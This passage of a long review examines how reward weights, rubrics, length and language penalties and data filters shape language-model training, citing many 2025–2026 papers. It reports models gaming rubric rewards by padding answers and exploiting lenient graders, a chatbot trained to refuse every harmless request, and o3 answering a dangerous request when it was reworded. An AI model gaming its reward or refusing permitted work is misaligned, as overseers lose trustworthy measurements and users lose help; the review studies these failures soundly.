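The paper's table of these results seems to have its two main column headings swapped. As printed, it shows the model trained on human safety data producing unsafe content a quarter of the time and almost never refusing a harmless request, the opposite of what the rest of the paper reports. The figures here follow the text, in which the model trained with the hand-set weights multiplied by ten is about as safe as the one trained on human data and refuses much less often.

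Replacing the fitted weights with ten times the hand-set weights cut unsafe answers from 5.5% to 1.4% but roughly doubled needless refusals, from 6.3% to 12.3%. The two models' F1 scores differ by just 1.2 points, so an engineer who looked only at F1 would think the models were similar. In a weighted average of the two error rates, the more cautious model does better if unsafe answers get more than about 59% of the weight.

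### Multiplying instead of adding

By August 2025 OpenAI had adopted a different formula for safety-related requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both come from reward models and run from 0 to 1. An equal-weight average would give 0.5 to both a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer and a perfectly safe but useless one. Multiplying the scores gives both answers 0. A refusal can still earn a high reward, because the helpfulness score also counts clear explanations and safe alternatives.

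The change was partly a response to refusals that depended too much on how a request was worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full electrical specifications for remotely igniting a firework compound when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when the same question began with "Tell me how". The new reward scores the answer's content. In a controlled comparison, it improved safety on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

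Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores removes the visible weights, but helpfulness can still make up for a minor violation. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 and perfect helpfulness earns 0.5. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 earns less, and one with 0.6 earns more. If the formula squared the safety score, the first answer would earn 0.25 and lose to both. Leaving both scores unsquared and deciding which violations count as half safe are therefore choices about how much helpfulness can offset a loss of safety.

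### Points in a rubric

In medicine, law and other fields where code can't check an answer against a single correct one, developers increasingly use rubrics. A grader model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the code multiplies each verdict by the criterion's points, adds the results and divides by the points available. The points can come from rubric designers, data on people's preferences, correlations among the criteria, or adjustment during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

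In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The model labelled each criterion, and the researchers assigned each label a weight by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". An important criterion and an optional one together therefore count as much as an essential one.

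In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity too quickly is also dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Suppose a long answer works through the formula and recommends all 780, and a short one recommends 150 and explains why.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer, 780 units | Short answer, 150 units |
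|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
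| Reward, out of 5.3 points | | 0.38 or 0.51 | 0.49 |

If a strict grader model gives the long answer no points for the half-met criterion, the safe answer wins by 0.49 to 0.38, but if a lenient one gives it the full 0.7 points, the dangerous answer wins by 0.51 to 0.49. This leniency is common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined about 53,000 cases in which a grader gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In a third of these cases, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one.

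The way a formula handles penalties can settle a question of value. Suppose a rubric awards up to 8 points for things to include and deducts 2 for one fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a standard formula that subtracts the 2 points, divides by 8 and raises any negative result to 0. An empty answer scores 0. An answer that earns no points and commits the fault also scores 0, so the fault doesn't lower its score. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding faults, so the empty answer scores 2 out of 10, or 0.2, and the faulty one scores 0. In *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, the standard formula has no floor, so the faulty answer would score −0.25. Anyone who believes that a harmful answer is worse than none has a reason to avoid the first formula.

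### Fixed weights and weights written by a model

If choosing weights is so hard, a developer could ask a language model to write them. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, tested this on agents, models that act by calling software tools. Their reward scores an agent on whether it chooses safe tools, passes them safe inputs, replies safely to the user and gets the job done. Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused. In one version, a language model wrote new weights for each task. In the other, the researchers fixed the weights for each type of task:

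| Type of task | Tool choice | Tool inputs | Reply | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

With fixed weights, three models scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety than with weights set for each task. Their scores on tool use ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. Loye and colleagues kept the fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. Fixed weights are also far easier to review, since a person can read twelve numbers in a minute but not a new set for each of 2,353 tasks.

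The most consequential judgment here may be how tasks are sorted into types. Helpfulness has six times the weight of safe tool choice in tasks classed as harmless, equal weight in those classed as sensitive, and no weight in those classed as harmful. An instruction like "clear unnecessary files" could be classed as harmless or sensitive, depending on whether anyone has a backup.

Other experiments also suggest that modest changes in weights have little effect on average scores. When Gunjal and colleagues dropped the importance labels, their model scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 37.2% with the labels. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with weights predicted by GPT-4o on three models, and the average scores differed by less than a point each time. An engineer could reasonably conclude that choosing between 0.7 and 0.6 isn't worth much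 time.

Loye and colleagues retrained an agent four times, leaving out one part of the reward each time, which is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Without the score for safe replies, the agent's safety fell from 84.1% to 72.1%. Without the score for tool inputs, safety rose to 90.3%, while its ability to use tools fell from 79.5% to 75.7%. They describe the full reward as necessary for balancing safety and usefulness, but a simple average of the two percentages is higher without the score for tool inputs, at 83.0 against 81.8. There are good reasons to keep that score, since an agent that passes the wrong inputs to its tools is unreliable. But whether the full reward strikes the right balance depends on how much safety is worth relative to tool use, which the paper doesn't state.

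Average benchmark scores can also hide the cases that matter most. If a model does slightly better on a hundred routine questions and much worse on one about an overdose, its average score may not change.

### Why rubrics reward padding

Most rubric criteria reward an answer for including something. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) reports that in RubricHub, a widely used collection, 90.2% of the criteria are of this kind and 8.6% require the answer to avoid something. With such a rubric, an extra paragraph might satisfy another criterion, and it loses no points unless it contains one of the few listed faults. Repetition, irrelevance and unanticipated errors have a weight of zero.

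Ryu and colleagues trained a small model on RubricHub's medical questions with the standard weighted sum. The share of rubric points it earned rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its answers grew to almost four times their original length, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 compared the answers without seeing the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. The damage was smaller on science questions, where the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons.

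As a remedy, Ryu and colleagues raised the weights of the criteria for things to avoid, but the answers stayed almost as long, with a win rate of 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, that every part of an answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct, brought the win rate to only 4.3%. Raising a weight can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list. A single yes-or-no criterion for the whole answer also probably gives a model little reason to cut ten needless sentences to five.

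Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern even with a strong grader model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A stronger grader therefore doesn't solve the problem when the rubric leaves out what makes an answer bad.

What did work for Ryu and colleagues was scoring every sentence. Their reward combines recall, the share of rubric points earned, with precision, the share of sentences that are necessary and correct:

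reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, this is the F1 formula again. The model trained with it won 68.0% of comparisons, and its answers were less than half as long as under the standard reward. But β is a weight too, and values above 1 favour recall. Raising it from 1 to 1.25 increased recall from 32.5% to 35.8% and lowered precision from 53.2% to 49.0%. Ryu and colleagues leave finding the best value to future work. For a medical chatbot, the best value depends on how many unnecessary or false sentences are worth accepting for one more relevant fact, and a nurse and a patient may well disagree about that.

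### Where the judgment goes when an algorithm fits the weights

OpenAI's method still depends on human judgment, because the algorithm that found the weights was reproducing a ranking based on rules people had written. Engineers did not have to guess 20 numbers, however, and the fitted weights kept the policy's ranking even where the helpfulness score favored a different order.

Some of those rules are open to dispute. When a person says they want to end their life, the rules require gentle encouragement to seek help and an apology that acknowledges the person's feelings. They also rank an answer higher if it leaves out links and other resources. Leaving them out avoids sending someone in Lagos an American phone number, but a crisis counsellor might reasonably want the model to find the right local number instead. Designers who agreed with the counsellor would rank the answers differently,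 and the same algorithm would then fit different weights.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the policy. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on what counts as unsafe and how the model should respond, and they leave the design of those policies outside the scope of their work. Their experiments use a simplified example policy. This scope is sensible for a paper on training methods, but a company that adopts the method without the stakeholder deliberation will get weights that faithfully implement the opinions of whoever wrote the rules.

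Even a ranking that everyone accepted would not determine how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The algorithm only compares answers to the same request. It learns that refusing to explain how to make a bomb is better than explaining it, and that answering a question about baseball is better than refusing. These comparisons don't determine how many refused baseball questions are worth accepting to prevent one set of bomb-making instructions. The fitted weights imply a tradeoff that nobody chose, which depends on the 1-point margin, the scale of the helpfulness score and the mix of training prompts. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten shifted this tradeoff without changing the order of the classes, and produced a safer model that refused more often.

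Some newer methods keep adjusting the weights during training. Huang and colleagues shift weight towards criteria that the model's best answers don't yet satisfy. With their settings, a criterion that those answers satisfy 50% of the way gets about 25 times the weight of an equally important one at 90%. This improved average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights, but it makes the weights depend on the model's current performance as well as on each criterion's importance. If the model nearly always gives a safe dose but often gets the tone wrong, most of the reward will depend on tone until the doses get worse.

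*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) guards against this by fixing an order of importance. Its weights also move towards criteria that the model often fails, but within each group of comparable criteria, a "nice-to-have" can never outweigh a "should-have", a should-have can never outweigh a "must-have", and things the answer must not do always count most. This order makes the value judgment visible to reviewers. However, it only compares individual criteria, while the reward adds them up. If a rubric has one must-have worth 3 points and four nice-to-haves worth 1 point each, an answer that meets all four nice-to-haves but not the must-have scores 4, while an answer that meets only the must-have scores 3.

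## Rules on format, language and length

Even rules that seem too minor to review can affect how often a model is right. A reward function may give points for putting reasoning between the right markers, keeping to one language and avoiding excessive length. These points are added to the points for correct answers, so each rule determines how much correctness to trade for tidiness, readability or speed.

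### DeepSeek's rewards for format and language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason in writing before it answers. The first version, R1-Zero, learned from two code-written rewards. The accuracy reward checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on a program. The format reward checks that the reasoning sits between two markers, which make it easy to find and study. DeepSeek gave the two rewards equal weight. If each is worth 1 point, a wrong answer with the markers scores the same as a right answer without them. With the 0.9 and 0.1 split in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the right answer would score 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1.

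The equal weights probably did little harm. Writing two markers is easy to learn, and once every answer in a group has them, the format reward no longer affects the advantages.

Language was a harder problem. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it difficult to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore introduced another reward and added it directly to the total:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

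Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. Reasoning that is half in the wrong language loses 0.5 points, which lowers the expected reward as much as a drop of 50 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language scores the same as an incorrect answer reasoned entirely in the right language.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the language reward slightly lowers performance, and accepts this because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the reasoning more readable. The evidence is a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, described in a supplement. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed stable, maths scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. The supplement shows the drop in coding scores on a graph but gives no number for it. The test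 also can't show how much performance R1 lost, since R1 is almost a hundred times larger. Readers can't easily judge whether the gain in readability was worth the lost performance, or whose preferences the reward served.

### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77% of its answers to maths problems written in Chinese. When they blocked every English word, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell by 5.6 percentage points. But it did better on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam when it could use only Chinese. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help. Using it to force or forbid switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500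 and 2.9 points on the exam questions.

The 5.6-point drop may overstate how much a language reward would lower performance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words can itself do damage, because it stops a model from writing what it was about to write. A model trained with a language reward can learn during training to reason well in one language. The experiment also tested only one model, and only on maths.

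It does allow a rough comparison with DeepSeek's weight. QwQ wrote about 4% of its text in the other language, which would lower its reward by about 0.04 under DeepSeek's formula. The accuracy it seemed to gain from mixing would raise the reward by 0.056. The two effects nearly cancel on these problems, so a modest change in the weight could determine whether training encourages or discourages mixing.

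Two papers from April 2026 cover more languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected reasoning from 17 models in 23 languages. Right answers were more common when the words switched into another language had the right meaning and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Wrong answers were more common when switching came in irregular bursts and, in a larger set of tests, when it was very frequent. How natural the mixture sounded made no significant difference. These are mostly correlations, and a model may switch more because it is already struggling.

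In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick one reasoning language for each question. With a small model, reasoning in another language solved roughly 3–9% of grade-school maths problems that reasoning in English got wrong, though this leaves out the problems on which English did better. The researchers found that the choice of language mattered less for maths in larger models, but that reasoning in a culture's own language still helped with questions about its customs. The overall gains were modest, and their largest model improved by less than a point on each of the two tests of cultural knowledge.

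These results suggest that some language switches help and others hurt. DeepSeek's formula can't tell them apart because it only counts words. A Chinese proof that names the "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in English loses as much reward as one that drifts into English for the same number of words.

The formula also doesn't measure how often the model switches languages. When Li and colleagues tested both DeepSeek models on Chinese maths problems, R1 switched in 27% of them. R1-Zero, whose training had no language reward and differed in other ways too, switched in only 11%. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in another language, 0.4% against 0.8%, so it scores better on the formula. A reader who finds each switch distracting might still prefer R1-Zero.

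### Who needs the reasoning in one language

A user who reads both English and Chinese may easily follow reasoning that mixes them. Someone who just wants the right answer may never read the reasoning, and is worse off if a language rule makes the model less accurate. The loss could be greatest for speakers of languages in which models reason poorly. Lin and Jurgens found that teaching models to switch between languages well helped most for languages with little training data.

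People who have to check the reasoning have the opposite interest. Lin and Jurgens found that questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, which a pharmacist in Bangkok probably couldn't check. But the user's language isn't always the right target, because a safety reviewer at the developer may read English and not Thai. DeepSeek's formula allows only one target language.

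One compromise is to let the model reason in any language but require the final answer to be in the user's language. This rule is easier to defend because everyone reads the answer. It is also needed, since the smallest model that Ye and colleagues started from answered Swahili maths questions in Swahili only 26% of the time, and their training didn't improve this. The compromise is still not enough for the pharmacist, who needs to read the steps as well as the conclusion.

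### The case for short reasoning

Models trained to reason often write far more than they need to. Developers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time. Each token takes computing power, so long reasoning costs more, uses more energy and keeps the user waiting. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) also cites many studies in which longer reasoning did not consistently improve results.

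Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. The model still solved more than 90% of the problems it had originally solved when it kept the first three-quarters of its reasoning, and about three-quarters of them when it kept only the first half. Cutting the reasoning also turned some wrong answers into right ones, apparently because the later steps had led the model away from the right answer.

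Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily shallower. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reason 30–50% more briefly than before. On competition problems, it took about as many steps as the original model, but its correct answers used about 35% fewer tokens per step. That is probably an improvement for someone checking the work. But *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) warns against cutting too far in safety-critical fields where people need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

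### What a longer answer has to earn

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe a simple length penalty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − γ × length

γ (gamma) is the penalty for each token. Suppose it is 0.1 per thousand tokens. A correct answer then earns 0.6 at 4,000 tokens and 0.4 at 6,000, so the extra 2,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than half, for example from 50% to above 75%. The table shows the chance of success needed at other lengths to match the expected reward of a 50% chance at 4,000 tokens.

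| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 7,000 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 0.2 | No chance is high enough |

A model that succeeds 70% of the time at 4,000 tokens gains no expected reward by continuing to 6,000, even if that would make it certain to be right. Beyond 10,000 tokens, a correct answer earns less than a wrong one. Answers to difficult questions can be that long. One of the small models that Peng and colleagues trained averaged about 12,000 tokens on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students.

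Developers can avoid such extremes with a smaller γ. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, using 6,000 tokens instead of 4,000 increases the expected reward if the chance of success rises from 50% to just over 51%. Choosing γ means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a cheaper, faster answer. A company paying for millions of answers a day has reason to choose a higher γ than a patient who asks whether five medicines are safe together and would probably be glad to wait another minute for a more accurate answer.

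### Harm to easy and hard problems

Peng and colleagues compared small models trained with and without a plain length penalty, but the training algorithms also differed slightly between the two.

| Starting model and test | Without penalty: accuracy, tokens | With penalty: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, grade-school maths | 85.1%, 1,921 | 76.1%, 421 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
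| DeepScaleR-1.5B, grade-school maths | 87.2%, 1,424 | 77.2%, 224 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 27.5%, 6,437 |

Accuracy fell much further on the easy problems than on the hard ones, although the paper emphasises the harm to hard problems. The losses on the AIME are also less certain, because it has only 30 problems and a drop of 3.3 points is equivalent to one problem.

Group relative scoring may help explain the losses on easy problems. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only by length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels γ, as it cancelled the penalty for a wrong answer. Choosing a tiny γ to protect accuracy therefore gives no protection in these groups, and the shortest answer always scores highest. DeepSeek's language reward has the same property. If answers are all correct, properly formatted and equally long, a single foreign word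 can determine which ones training encourages.

Peng and colleagues point to another distortion in groups that include wrong answers, which earn 0 whatever their length and pull down the group's average. Before the division, the formula in effect compares a correct answer's length with the average correct length multiplied by the share of answers that are correct. If only a quarter are correct, an answer of average correct length is treated as four times longer than it should be.

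Li, Lou and colleagues give an example of a weight that failed to control length. They tested weights of 0.01 and 0.2 in an existing method that penalises correct answers that are long for their group.

| Training | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | MATH500: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |

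Making the weight 20 times larger shortened the MATH500 answers by only 6% but lowered accuracy by another 15.5 points. On the harder competition, it made the answers longer. Even the weight of 0.01, which looks mild, lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 11 points.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Several groups have tried to shorten answers to easy problems without shortening answers to hard ones. *Apriel-Reasoner* applies a length penalty only as an answer approaches the maximum length. For a correct answer, the code multiplies the penalty by the fraction of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct answer incurs a quarter of the usual penalty, and if all eight succeed, each incurs the whole penalty.

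With a fixed penalty, the model scored 71.7% on the AIME 2025, below the 73.3% it had scored before training. With the adjusted penalty it scored 78.3% and used only 2% more tokens. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. Pardinas and colleagues ran each test 20 times but still urge caution, since the 6.6-point difference between the two penalties is about two problems out of 30. The adjusted penalty also did better on the other three benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, which makes the result more convincing. Peng and colleagues found a similar difference when their own method scaled the penalty by the success rate. It scored 26.5% on the AIME 2025, compared with 21.9% for a fixed version, while scores on MATH500 hardly changed.

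Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length itself as a sign of difficulty. A correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks as the answer grows:

reward = 1 + α / √length

With α at 4, the reward is 1.40 for an answer of 100 tokens and 1.20 for one of 400, a drop of 0.20. Going from 10,000 tokens to 12,000 lowers it by less than 0.004. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% on the AIME 2024, compared with 54.7% before training and 48.7% with an existing penalty that adjusts for the typical length of answers to each question. On grade-school problems, its answers shrank by 87%, from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%, or 25 more wrong answers per thousand questions. A company running a homework app might accept this trade-off more readily than the pupils who get the wrong answers.

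All of these methods treat a problem as easy if the model usually solves it, or solves it briefly, and none accounts for how much a mistake would matter. Converting a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres is easy arithmetic, so the pressure to be brief would be strongest there, even though a second check would take little time and could prevent a serious overdose.

### Adding or multiplying

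Some length penalties add a separate score for brevity:

reward = correctness + λ × brevity

A model can then earn points by writing something short and wrong. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several values of λ, and each time the answers quickly got shorter and performance fell. Giving the brevity score only to correct answers closes this loophole, but it requires a clear verdict of right or wrong. They multiply instead, which also works when a reward model gives partial credit:

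reward = quality / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is. Because the formula compares each answer with others to the same question, answers to a hard problem can be long without a larger penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% using 11,079 tokens after ordinary training.

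Li, Lou and colleagues write that multiplying eliminates the trade-off coefficient λ, but α has a similar effect. At their value of 0.33, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long gets 0.60. Doubling the length therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than about a quarter, say from 60% to over 75%. To set α, they looked for the strongest penalty that would still leave a typical good answer with a positive advantage. That is a sensible way to keep training stable, but it doesn't account for what users would give up for a faster reply.

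### Deciding when an answer is too long

The measures researchers use to compare these methods involve the same choice. Han and colleagues criticise a rival method, Laser, for doubling the length of a model's answers to grade-school problems, from 469 tokens to 965, and call such reasoning unnecessarily long. But accuracy also rose, from 87.0% to 91.6%. Their own method used 324 tokens and scored 86.1%, so whether Laser's extra 641 tokens were unnecessary depends on how much 5.5 points of accuracy are worth.

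One measure in the survey by Zhu and Li squares a model's accuracy and divides the result by the average length of its output. On this measure, a model that is right 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens scores no higher than one that is right 64% of the time with 1,000.

Peng and colleagues score a model by the percentage of tokens it saves, plus three times any percentage gain in accuracy or minus five times any percentage loss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scores 0.25 when trained with the plain length penalty and 0.23 when trained without it, although it is more accurate on average without the penalty, at 68.1% against 64.6%. If accuracy gains were multiplied by four instead of three, the model trained without the penalty would score higher, at about 0.27 to 0.25.

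## Filters and vetoes

A bad filter is harder to detect than a bad weight. If the engineer of the medicines chatbot gives readability too little weight, the training logs still contain a readability score for every answer, and a colleague can see if it falls. A filter removes a question, an answer or a criterion before scoring. The chatbot's five-word minimum for questions drops "Ibuprofen while pregnant?", so the average reward covers only longer questions and can keep rising while the model gets worse at short ones. A reviewer can find the problem only by looking at the removed questions, which the developer may not have kept.

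### Choosing the training questions

Every question in R1's reinforcement learning was in Chinese or English, and the 26,000 maths problems included no proofs. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that proofs were left out because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Leaving them out makes sense, because a reward that can't distinguish good proofs from bad ones may encourage bad ones. But on the remaining maths problems, a matching final answer earns full credit, however weak the argument behind it. This is better for an engineer who needs a number than for a student who needs to follow the derivation. The language filter may help explain why R1 sometimes replies in English to people who write in a third language, though DeepSeek suspects that the underlying model, which learned mostly from Chinese and English text, plays a part.

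Mu and colleagues used automated methods, including a moderation model that detects unsafe content, to collect safety-related requests for their rule-based rewards and label how the chatbot should respond to each. People agreed with 85% of the automatic "answer" labels. They put the other requests, roughly one in seven, in a refusal category. For those requests, the reward encouraged the opposite of what people wanted, and no one could detect this from the reward's weights.

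### Whose questions a filter removes

The best measurements of whose language is removed by filters come from web text, which developers clean before pretraining. These measurements are relevant here because developers can use the same kinds of classifier to choose questions for reinforcement learning.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the banned-word list used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages, removed a disproportionate share of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 newer filters that use trained models instead of word lists. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the English associated with white Americans. However, a classifier had sorted the texts into these two groups. When native speakers checked a sample from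 C4, they found features of African American Language in less than a third of the texts to which the classifier gave its highest confidence scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the filters may have been removing junk.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined how mentioning different groups affects whether systems flag a sentence as harmful. They tested four filters and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content). The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged by the three guardrails and by a list of sexual terms.

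| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary text, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The gaps may also partly reflect what web pages say about each group, since pornography mentions some groups more than others. Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Two readers are too few to establish how much over-flagging there is, especially as the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, their judgments make it unlikely that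 most of the flagged sentences deserved removal.

Even an "English only" rule can exclude some people who write in English. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes a program that estimates how likely a text is to be English and drops anything below a confidence threshold, which would remove non-standard and minority English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that language identification is unreliable for minority dialects. If the health service used such a rule, the chatbot would train on fewer messages from patients who write in those dialects, and its average reward might improve.

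### Leaving out close comparisons

DeepSeek also filtered the training data for the reward model that scores R1's answers for helpfulness. Its DeepSeek-V3 model compared each pair of answers four times, using a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a score difference of more than 1.

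If the five possible verdicts are scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the filter can remove a mild preference on which all four verdicts agree and keep a strong one that one verdict contradicts. Four verdicts of "A is slightly better" average exactly 1, so the filter removes the pair. Three verdicts of "A is significantly better" and one of "B is slightly better" average 1.25, so the filter keeps the pair.

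The filter is reasonable because close verdicts are more likely to be wrong, and mislabelled pairs are of little use for training a reward model. But the choice between a thorough answer and a readable one is often close, and people's priorities matter most in those cases. The reward model still has to score such answers during R1's training, without the examples that could have trained it to rank them. Group relative scoring can then turn a tiny difference between two scores into a large advantage.

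The four verdicts also all came from DeepSeek-V3, so their disagreements show where that model is inconsistent. A pair on which a nurse and a patient would disagree could still pass easily.

### The model that refused every harmless request

Missing examples can do the same damage as deleted ones. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the first attempt to train a comparison model on human safety data failed badly. Labellers had to collect four varied answers to each request and rate them from 1 to 7. For harmless requests, the answers needed to include some refusals that labellers could rate low, but the instructions did not specify how often. Only a third of the data for harmless requests contained a refusal.

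The data had about as many requests the chatbot should refuse as requests it should answer. Nearly every request it should refuse came with an example of a good refusal, but only one in three harmless requests came with an example of a bad one, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The reward model trained on this data gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, so refusing scored well whatever the request. After training, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and got a perfect score for safety.

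The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. It probably had such a large effect because the other 99% contained no unsafe requests and so provided little training on when to refuse. Someone who reviewed the data from the largest category to the smallest would have looked at the safety examples last.

The researchers discovered the problem only after the training run had finished. To fix it, they replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless request in the data with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. They trained a model on the corrected data and used it in their published comparisons, but it still refused too often.

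Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the model writes one, but the mix of training requests still matters. Mu and colleagues normally trained with equal numbers of requests the model should refuse firmly and requests it should answer. When they varied this ratio and kept the reward the same, safety and willingness to answer moved in opposite directions, so a developer can make a model more cautious by changing only the mix of requests.

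Changing the mix doesn't always involve a trade-off. Requests from people who want to harm themselves were initially about a quarter as common as requests the model should answer, and the model was poor at the gentle style they required. Making them roughly as common improved the style without hurting the other measures of safety behaviour. The original mix gave the model the least practice with the most vulnerable users, apparently for no benefit.

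### Answers the code cannot read

A program that checks answers first has to find them in the response. R1 had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a specified format, such as a box. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes the answer only from between two markers, so a correct answer outside them earns no credit for accuracy. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, is more forgiving. If the markers are missing, its code passes the whole response to a grader model.

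Strict rules make checking more reliable. If the code searched the whole response for the right number, a model could earn credit by listing several candidates. But they can also penalise ordinary ways of writing. If the chatbot's checker recognises "2.5 ml" but not "2,5 ml", training will discourage the notation that many European patients use, and the logs will record those answers as medical errors.

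Length limits have a similar effect, because a response cut off before it finishes has no final answer to check. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the limit. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that performance and response length both jumped at that point. The model could probably have solved some of the problems it failed earlier if it had been allowed more tokens.

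The grader can also fail. In Tian and colleagues' system, if the call that checks an answer still fails after up to three retries, the answer scores 0. A network fault can therefore produce the same reward as a wrong answer.

### Criteria that disappear during training

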